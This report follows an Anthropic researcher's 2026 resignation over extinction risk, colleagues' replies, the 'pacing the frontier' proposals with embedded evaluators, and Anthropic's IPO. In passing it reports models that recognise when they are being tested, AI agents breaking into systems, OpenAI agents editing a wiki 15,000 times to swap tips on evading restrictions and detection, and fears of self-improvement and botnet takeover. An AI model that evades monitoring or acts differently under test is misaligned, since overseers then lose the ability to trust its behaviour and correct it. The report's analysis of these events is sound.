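In his most quoted claim, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said that executives use moderate language with the press but "express fear privately". The claim includes a date but no probability, so "could" might mean anything from a remote chance to even odds.

Coxon faulted the two companies for different things. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were trying to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake. He considered it inadequate given the pressure it was under.

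On this view, the labs are unlikely to slow down by themselves, because a lab that trusts no one else to be careful has no reason to stop, and its rivals may think the same way. Coxon also objected to companies making the decision at all, writing that the final stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", a workplace chat program. He added that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

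Coxon also asked researchers still at the labs whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL [reinforcement learning] run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He wrote that they could carry on with their work because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to "call for different conditions".

In interviews that week, Coxon was more specific about timing. He told the *Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. State of AI noted that people can check this prediction. Coxon also spoke to WIRED. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports on that interview and uses the phrase "crunch time for humanity" in its headline.

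### Was he a whistleblower?

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in the headline of its interview with him, published on 9 September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

Forlini (2026) wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's lost shares showed he was "putting his money where his mouth is". They are good evidence that he was not talking up Anthropic for profit. His OpenAI holding complicates this, since OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and was preparing its own IPO. But he had attacked OpenAI in the same thread and said its staff understood the danger less well than Anthropic's did, which was unlikely to raise the value of that holding.

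Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come later. He said that a lab under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process", and that models were getting harder to monitor. He called it "just a daily fact" of working with them that they recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. He thought the summer's break-ins by AI agents had made the danger evident.

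A whistleblower normally exposes wrongdoing that an organisation has kept hidden. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" about either company's practices, and Coxon's answer to Axios supports this. The closest Coxon came to exposing anything in the thread was his claim that executives are more frightened than they admit in public. In the quoted passages he named no executive and gave no example, and Anthropic had itself listed threats to humanity among the technology's possible effects.

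"Dissenter" is therefore a better word for Coxon than "whistleblower". If he had described a specific safety failure that Anthropic was hiding, its lawyers would have had to consider whether IPO investors needed to know about it. His forecast of how competition would affect the company gave them much less to investigate.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X before the next morning's news reports. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on the way to one. Newport quoted the reply in full in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

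Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, a qualification that most headlines left out. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he was worried instead about superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement.

The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out that Hubinger's timescale also differed from Coxon's. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's figure covered ten years. Someone could accept Hubinger's figure and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. When Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, he confirmed that people at Anthropic hold the belief but did not endorse the date.

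The figure is Hubinger's personal estimate of something that has never happened, and it isn't based on any measurement. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because it covers only ten years, while the survey's questions had no such limit.

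His admission that there was no plan was only partly new. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic had said in March 2023 that making powerful systems reliably safe was an unsolved problem. The new part was that three and a half years later, with far stronger models on sale, the person leading the work did not think the company was clearly on course to solve it.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a longer reply, saying he was writing in a personal capacity. He agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something about as bad, possibly within a few years, and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology first, and would misuse it or build it less safely.

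Marks also explained that engineers cannot program an AI model's behaviour as they program ordinary software. They have methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior", but none that reliably align a model, and he cited the summer's break-ins as proof that models often misbehave badly. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. This plan relies on AI helping to build the next AI, the process that Coxon and Hubinger fear.

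Marks wrote that many staff at the labs "desperately want to slow down", and he had signed the employees' letter in July for that reason. He stayed at Anthropic because he hoped his safety research would make the worst outcomes less likely.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Two members of OpenAI's safety staff, also writing in a personal capacity, said that the labs should slow down.

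These replies confirmed much of what Coxon had written about beliefs and motives, but almost nothing about conduct, since neither Hubinger nor Marks wrote that Anthropic had skipped a safety step. Some agreement was to be expected, because Anthropic recruits people who take extinction seriously, and a number of them will share Coxon's fear. State of AI presented it as natural that one of them would occasionally act on it.

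### Why this resignation drew more attention

Researchers had left AI labs with similar warnings before. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026. About a million people viewed his warning that "the world is in peril". All three were better known or more senior in safety work than Coxon.

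Nolan saw two differences. Most of the earlier public criticism had been about OpenAI, while Anthropic, which presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety, had largely escaped it. This time, serving employees also backed the person who left. For paddo, the second difference explained nearly everything, because one man's claim became a disclosure once the company's alignment lead endorsed it and gave a number. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for public relations staff, similarly argued that a company can handle a critic who leaves more easily than colleagues who stay and agree with him.

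Lichtenberg looked for the explanation in public opinion, which had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Forlini also pointed to the Hugging Face breach, which had given people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

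The view counts don't show which of these mattered most. ContentGrip reports nearly 76 million views overnight, but Hubinger's reply and a *Journal* exclusive on the resignation came out during the same hours. Each probably helped. Lichtenberg also described a less flattering mechanism, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and they repeat it, so others hear it more often too. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more than Sharma or Hinton.

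Politicians responded within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, although paddo noted that Sanders was already drafting one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat with her own AI bill, said it was "past time" for Congress to act (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

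### From racing to cutting corners

The part of Coxon's case that bears most directly on Anthropic is the one he gave Axios in a sentence: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." With the steps that he and Marks supplied elsewhere, the argument runs like this:

1. Future AI systems could kill everyone, and nobody has a method that reliably makes them safe.
2. Making them safer takes time, for testing, human oversight and research into how the models work.
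3. Each lab believes that less careful rivals are close enough to overtake it.
4. A lab that believes this will sooner or later skip a safety step to save time.
5. So even a lab that understands the danger will build such systems with less care than it knows they need.

Hubinger and Marks accept the first premise, but executives at both companies have questioned the second. Nolan reported their view that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually seem to follow users' intentions better. Nolan also noted that the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model does go wrong. Some safety work clearly involves a trade-off, as OpenAI found with the monitoring it introduced over the summer.

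The third premise concerns what labs believe, and the evidence for it is strong. Marks described the belief, and Anthropic used it in February to justify dropping its promise to pause. Labs continued to have new reasons to hold it. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, ten days after announcing a slowdown, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

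Coxon told Mills that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" at the labs about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. A mistaken belief about a rival creates the same pressure as a correct one, so this does not weaken his argument. It does suggest that labs might race less if they knew more about each other's progress, as the model of two competing firms that Clark described in August also implied.

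Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Coxon said that a lab under pressure "has to" cut corners, but pressure only makes this more likely, and he had not seen it happen at Anthropic. The company's record over the year is mixed. By spring it had fallen behind on vetting training exercises, which was cutting a corner whether or not anyone had decided to. But its freeze in April and its training pause in the summer both put it at some disadvantage.

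In a more recent case, City AM cites a *Financial Times* report that the UK AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Skipping an outside test to release a model sooner would be the kind of shortcut Coxon had in mind, but it is unclear whether haste was the reason here. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

The argument still supports the claim that the more pressure a careful lab faces, the more likely it is to do less than it thinks it should. But the premises don't involve shareholders, and a lab that stayed private would face the same race, so the argument does not by itself show that an IPO makes matters worse. That conclusion requires Marks's other reason, commercial incentives, and some evidence that public investors would make them stronger.

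### What critics disputed

Several journalists complained that Coxon had offered no evidence. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and wrote that Coxon had proposed no legislation and named no project that a regulator could stop. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and expected this to lead to "terrible policy".

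Part of this criticism is unfair. Coxon did suggest the temporary ban, even if he said little about how it would work. And if his concern was that competition would wear down a lab's standards in future, he could hardly have had documents to prove it. But he also wrote in his first post that neither company "is acting responsibly", in the present tense. That accusation needs examples, and what he told Axios about Anthropic leaves it with little support. It is justified only if building the technology at all under these conditions is irresponsible, which seems to be what he meant. Forlini saw one advantage in the lack of detail, since other researchers might find it easier to speak if they did not have to prove their claims.

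The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport criticized the forecast. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools and few limits that runs for days without supervision while a language model with its guardrails removed suggests the next step. He considers ordinary coding agents different, citing an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of their work that found no high-severity incidents. He does not believe that agents based on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. He proposes ending development of the dangerous kind, which he thinks would cost Anthropic and OpenAI almost no revenue.

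Newport's distinction is useful and consistent with Hubinger's view that current models carry little risk. Others share his doubts about superintelligence. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported that critics of Anthropic's warning were not convinced. Deutscher noted that no lab had announced a working system that improves itself. But the limits Newport relies on were changing quickly. On the same Tuesday, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion and one of the hardest in mathematics. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude had taken 11 days to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that computers can check, a task that people had expected to take years. These results weaken arguments based on the limits of today's models, though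 they do not show that superintelligence is near.

Newport's remedy would also be harder to apply than he suggests. Without tests like those run that summer, labs would know less about the systems they sell. Businesses also value agents in large part because they can work independently for long stretches, so a ban on such work could cost a good deal of revenue. A narrower rule against giving any agent hacking tools, weak limits and no live supervision all at once would meet much of his concern. Both companies had moved in that direction since July.

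Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* disputed Coxon's statement that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". It gave two examples of activities that might be as dangerous, a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal and the continued emission of greenhouse gases. Coxon could answer that neither would be likely to kill every human being, but that answer works only if AI has a substantial chance of doing so, which is the point in dispute.

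The objection that carries the most weight at Anthropic is the company's own founding argument that if careful people stop, the work goes on without them. Stanciuc described this as a trap in which nobody thinks they can stop alone, "because stopping hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it". On this view, Coxon's resignation made the industry slightly less careful, and it would become much less careful if Anthropic withdrew.

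Coxon's proposal avoids part of this, because a ban on improving model capabilities would apply to every lab, so no careful company would have to let a careless one get ahead. His job also matters. When a pretraining researcher leaves, a lab loses someone who makes its models stronger, whereas if someone like Marks left, it would lose safety work. And any lab that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can use the founding argument to justify continuing, at any level of danger.

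A general ban would still need governments to agree to it and a way to check that everyone complies, including labs in China. However, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had just won the Group of 20's support for guidelines that favour lighter regulation. A few days earlier, President Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that the contest was between the United States and China. So Coxon had an answer to the objection in principle, but the labs could still say that the conditions for stopping did not exist.

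### Anthropic's response

On Wednesday 9 September, the Associated Press and other outlets reported that Anthropic had still not commented. For about a day, its employees' posts were the closest thing to a company response. Huamani (2026), writing for the Associated Press, instead quoted an earlier statement that Anthropic was taking action to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

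A spokesperson then said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had "always been transparent" that AI would bring enormous benefits and unprecedented risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That description fits the policy before February better than the one in force in September, which leaves those decisions largely to Anthropic's leadership.

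The spokesperson also said the world would benefit if AI companies had a "lawful, verifiable way" to coordinate the pace of their releases. "Lawful" probably refers to antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back products risk prosecution. That risk might prevent private labs from coordinating a slowdown even if they all wanted one.

The statement was about pacing releases, whereas Coxon wanted a halt to improvements in the models themselves. A lab that delays a release can still use the model for its own research, including work on the next model. Since recursive self-improvement would happen inside a lab, slower releases would not address most of Coxon's and Hubinger's worry.

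On 13 September, Dario Amodei told CNN that "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". As paddo observed, Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not the remedy, because he wanted to pace development without halting model training.

### How the resignation became a story about the IPO

Many of the reports mentioned that Anthropic was about to go public. City AM wrote in its headline that the warning "dogs" the company's IPO push, and Nolan described both labs as struggling, before an offering, to balance safety research against the development that wins customers. ContentGrip wrote that safety was part of Anthropic's pitch to investors, so visible disagreement among its staff could become a business problem.

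State of AI drew the most specific connection, noting that Anthropic would soon have to describe its risks in a prospectus for which it was legally liable. If it used Hubinger's words, it would give lawyers and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, an official admission that its product might be catastrophic and that it had no plan for the worst case. If it used milder words, a senior employee would be on record contradicting it. The AI investor and researcher Azeem Azhar wrote on X that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, "this risk better appear on their S-1", the filing that contains the prospectus.

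The dilemma was real, but State of AI overstated it. One scientist's personal estimate does not commit the company, and a prospectus can mention extreme outcomes without giving them a probability. State of AI itself expected Anthropic to compromise by describing catastrophic risk as a matter of regulation, reputation and legal liability.

Some people suspected that the episode was a stunt to promote the offering. A few facts fit this theory. Talk of extinction had long helped Anthropic stand out as the responsible lab. According to paddo, the *Journal* published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy reposted the thread within 15 minutes. The timing shows that Coxon had arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign with a message often do, but it does not show that Anthropic was involved. State of AI thought it implausible that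 any bank preparing a $2 trillion offering would want the company's alignment lead to announce that there was no plan. Coxon's lost shares also count against the theory.

Coxon blamed the race between labs and did not say that the IPO had made Anthropic less careful. His closest known reference to the IPO was a remark to Axios about Anthropic's valuation, which he made to defend his motives. The IPO probably did make leaving more expensive for him. If he had stayed two more months, until early November, he would have received his first shares within days of the listing, on the timetable that Reuters had reported the week before.

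## 9 to 14 September 2026: calls to slow down, and Axios's report that the IPO would go ahead

On Saturday 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman agreed the same day. Fortune also published an interview in which Altman ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026. Anthropic was still preparing to list that autumn, and some people on social media suggested it might want to wait too. On Monday 14 September, Axios reported that Anthropic would probably go ahead with the listing.

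### What Amodei promised

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown now. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

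He had seen little sense in a pause when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Under what he called pacing, companies would keep training models but take "adequate time" to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

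His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
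3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with those that suit everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. This went well beyond Anthropic's existing agreement with METR, which covered the summer's incidents and initially ran for eight weeks. Limits on pace belonged to the second step, which needed other companies to join in, so Anthropic had not promised to release models more slowly by itself. Amodei added that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

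The promise on evaluators was also voluntary. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release, and in February Anthropic had shown that it could drop a voluntary commitment. But evaluators' freedom to publish gives them some power over a company that markets itself on safety.

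According to Nolan, researchers found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents hijacked a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap tips on evading restrictions and detection. An evaluator inside OpenAI who learned of this and was free to publish could have told the public.

Anthropic wanted governments to make the other labs accept evaluators too. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, went further in a post the same day, quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). She called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also wanted the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China.

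### How the other labs responded

Altman wrote on X that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". He promised more details "soon". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the post. Axios reported that Altman had already said on a podcast in July that the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

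Altman gave an interview to Fortune on Friday 11 September. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of capability. Altman also suggested that the leading companies might be close to announcing a pact to slow down, but he did not commit OpenAI to a particular pause.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI and rents computing capacity to Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right". According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday. Labs that had feuded for years now agreed in public, which made a later agreement easier to imagine. But supporting a slower pace committed them to little, because nobody had yet said what the limit would be or how to measure it.

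They were still working on that in December. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, published the company's own loss figures. It welcomed the idea but gave three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, including that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

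Amodei turned his plan into legislative proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed five principles, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Nearly three months after the September pledges, common limits on pace were still a proposal.

### OpenAI puts off its listing

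Altman told Fortune that safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". Asked whether that meant 2027, he answered, "I would say not 2026." He said OpenAI first had work to do on safety and alignment, and on how companies and governments could cooperate. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quote him as "happy to be able to do that as a private company".

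Safety cannot be the whole explanation for OpenAI's delay. According to Ma, the *New York Times* reported in late June that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027. The Hugging Face breach came two weeks later. A leading consideration in June was SpaceX's IPO, which had raised $85 billion before the shares jumped and then quickly tumbled. By September, however, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that markets "aren't the culprit".

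Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI may have leaned towards 2027 because of the market and then ruled out 2026 because of safety. Or Altman may have cited safety because it was a more attractive reason for a plan he already had. It is not possible to tell which from his words alone. He was not answering Amodei's essay, which appeared the day after he gave the interview.

The delay still put pressure on Anthropic. Berkowitz and Phifer wrote that Altman had put the ball "squarely" in Amodei's court. Comparing the two companies was a little unfair, because OpenAI was confirming a date it already preferred, while Anthropic would have had to abandon preparations that were weeks from completion.

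Altman also said that moments like this were the reason for putting up with OpenAI's unusual structure, which combines a nonprofit with a business. He said the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Staying private would not free OpenAI from its existing shareholders, but it would avoid adding a public share price that reacted to every such decision.

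### What investors feared

Two days before Amodei's essay, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported that talk of extinction had not much worried people who follow AI companies. When Axios asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, he answered "No." The question did not usually come up in his meetings.

Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might help the IPO, and said that public attention of this kind is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". He argued that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy more of it to defend themselves, so spending that was once optional becomes necessary.

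Governments can also restrict the sale of a dangerous product, which Singh's argument leaves out. Export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend its best models for several weeks that year. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some of his peers feared the talk of doom would backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute the other shareholders.

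Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about ordinary failures. He pointed to CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. The incidents Anthropic had disclosed since July were closer to this than to a global catastrophe. A Claude model that deleted a customer's records could cost Anthropic money without threatening anyone's life.

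These views are a rough guide to demand for the shares. They came from four people, two of them analysts, and Peck spoke to them before the heads of the two leading labs called for a slowdown.

Markets reacted on Monday 14 September. Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that the chip company Nvidia fell 3.4% and SpaceX 2%. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo. The S&P 500 index of large American companies closed only 0.5% lower, and more of its members rose than fell.

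Other news was also pushing share prices down. Oil prices had jumped, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. AI shares had also been under pressure for some time because investors feared they were too expensive.

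Some investors appear to have taken the calls for a slowdown seriously. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 1.67%, while the communication services group, which includes Google's owner, Alphabet, rose 2.79%. Investors may have expected labs to spend less on chips, though one day's prices are weak evidence. A later OpenAI listing also meant that SoftBank would wait longer for a large payout, which was another reason for its shares to fall.

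### The Axios report

That morning, Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that Anthropic was "still likely to go public in 2026", according to "multiple sources". He also cited a Business Insider report that the company had decided to list on the Nasdaq. Choosing an exchange does not set a date, but it suggests that preparations were continuing.

Primack did not name his sources or describe their jobs. People who know a company's listing plans often work on the deal or stand to gain from it, so they may be well informed but also want it to look secure. The headline was stronger than the claim his sources supported. A listing "in 2026" could have come in late December, almost two months after the date Reuters had reported. The forecast proved correct, as Anthropic's shares began trading in November, in what CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this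 week* called one of the largest IPOs of all time.

Primack's reasons were about money, competitors and markets. They could all hold even if Hubinger was right to put the chance of human extinction above 10%, and nothing in the article implied that the safety warnings were wrong. If Singh was right, a real danger could even increase demand for the shares, so strong demand could not show that Anthropic's models were safe.

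Primack's first reason was that neither Anthropic's business nor investors' fear of missing out had changed in a week. He accepted that pacing might delay new models, but saw an "insane amount of untapped revenue" in the ones already on sale. This is convincing for the next few quarters but less so for the valuation, because bankers were basing it on forecast revenue for 2028. The models on sale in September 2026 would be two years old by then, so a long slowdown could lower the share price well before it reduced sales.

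The damage would be smaller if competitors slowed down too, and Primack pointed out that Anthropic's top rival had made similar pledges. The two companies' pledges on evaluators were similar, but neither company had accepted a limit on pace. OpenAI announced its own slowdown in August and started training a stronger model later that month. Anthropic had not put itself at a disadvantage, largely because the pledges did not yet require either company to give up much. A real limit would also have to apply to Google and developers in China.

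Alphabet and SpaceX, which also develop frontier AI, were already publicly traded when Anthropic was preparing its IPO. Their example shows that a publicly traded company can build frontier AI. Investors can learn less from it about how Anthropic's shares would behave, because Alphabet also earns money from advertising and SpaceX from rockets and satellites. Anthropic depends on Claude, so an accident or a new law that reduced sales of AI models would hurt it much more.

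Primack also mentioned what he called a cynical argument, that pacing could improve Anthropic's finances by reducing its spending on computing. Existing contracts limited the savings, because Anthropic had to keep paying SpaceX for its data centre however fast it trained new models. It could move some of that capacity from research to serving customers, which would bring in revenue, and it could sign fewer new contracts. But safer training also uses computing, as OpenAI had found with its new monitoring.

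The simplest reason for going ahead was that Anthropic still needed the money. Primack granted that it could delay and raise more from private investors, but thought no frontier lab could stay out of the capital markets for long. Private investors had financed Anthropic as recently as May, so it could probably have waited a little longer. OpenAI also needed a lot of capital, but Altman said it felt no pressure to list. The need for money explains why Anthropic wanted an IPO at some point, but not why it had to be that autumn.

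Primack named one thing that could change Anthropic's course, "a major unwinding of the AI trade", meaning a large, broad fall in AI shares. By his account, a new safety incident would threaten the listing only if it frightened investors enough to cause such a fall. Stocks had opened lower that morning, but not drastically, and he found it hard to separate the effect of the AI news from the effects of oil prices and interest rates. The S&P 500 closed down only half a percent.

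### Would going public make Anthropic more open?

Primack's remaining argument was the only one about safety. He wrote that Anthropic "might actually view" the weekend's events as strengthening the case for an IPO, because a public company has to be more transparent and transparency improves safety. He did not attribute this view to anyone at Anthropic, which had legal reasons to avoid promoting its offering, so his article does not establish that the company's leaders held it.

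American securities law requires companies to disclose some safety problems. A prospectus must describe the material factors that make the shares a risky investment. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size.

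Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something it had to include. The company can be liable even if nobody meant to mislead investors. Its directors and banks can be liable too, unless they took reasonable care to check the document. A company faces no comparable legal risk for an ordinary blog post about safety, which is the best argument for Primack's point.

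The problem is that the materiality test concerns investors' money. OpenAI's agents made 15,000 edits to a wiki to help each other avoid detection, which would interest anyone worried about losing control of AI. But the direct cost to a company worth about a trillion dollars would be trivial, so OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the episode was not material. Early warnings often involve little financial loss, because people notice them before much has gone wrong.

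Extinction fits the test poorly for a different reason. The harm could not be larger, but investors cannot protect themselves from it by selling their shares, and Sarma said they seldom ask about it. Securities law also does not require a lab to let outsiders test its models, to reveal what its unreleased systems can do, or to explain why it thinks a model is safe enough to release.

A listed company must publish regular reports and announce certain events promptly, but it has no general duty to disclose everything investors might want to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the main rule against misleading statements. A company's statements must still not be half-truths. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule giving companies four business days to report a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material.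 The rule concerns harm to a company's own systems and data, so when a lab's agents break into somebody else's computers, it fits the victim's position better than the lab's.

Listed companies do not appear to have disclosed the summer's incidents faster than private ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, both private, reported theirs in July. Meta, which is listed, followed in August. Google's owner is also listed, and news of the Gemini break-ins came in September. The comparison is rough because the companies may have found their incidents at different times.

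AI safety laws can require more disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, whether or not they have public shareholders. In June, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass that law and similar ones in New York and Illinois. He then argued that it was time to go "beyond transparency" to binding rules, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

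Public ownership could also make a lab less open. Anthropic's shares were not yet listed when Amodei published his essay, so only other companies' share prices fell. After a listing, a similar essay could lower the value of Anthropic's own shares, which it uses to pay staff and help fund its growth. Shareholders often sue when bad news lowers a share price, so company lawyers would have reason to scrutinize posts like Hubinger's or a long voluntary report on what Claude did wrong. Anthropic might then publish less, though what it did publish might be more accurate.

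The public was therefore likely to learn much more from the IPO about Anthropic's finances, contracts and owners than about its models. Giving the evaluators the right to publish was a more promising way to inform people about the models, and Anthropic could do that without an IPO.

### The case for waiting

Primack explained only briefly why some people thought Anthropic might delay the IPO, citing new questions about product liability and regulation. Both made the company harder to value. It was hard to predict how courts would divide the blame for damage like that caused by the summer's incidents among a developer, a testing company and a customer. If a costly ruling came after the IPO, buyers of the shares might claim that the prospectus had understated the risk.

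Congress was considering new controls on AI, and Anthropic was asking for a law that could stop it from selling a model. Investors might have learned more about the coming rules if the company had waited a few months, or they might have learned very little. Choe reported that President Trump was playing down the need for his administration to check AI's development. Settled rules could take years, and a company can go public without them by disclosing in its prospectus that the rules are uncertain.

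Karpf wrote that Amodei was "very concerned about all this", yet not concerned enough to delay the IPO. Karpf took this as a sign that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest could not be aligned, and concluded that the AI industry could not be relied on to restrain itself.

Delaying the IPO would certainly have been a costlier signal than an essay, but it is less clear whether it would have made anyone safer. Anthropic could have raised money privately and kept training at the same speed, and its private investors would still have wanted growth. The stronger safety argument for waiting is that Anthropic could have settled the terms of its evaluators' access, and perhaps agreed on a common limit with OpenAI, before it had public shareholders who might object to the cost.

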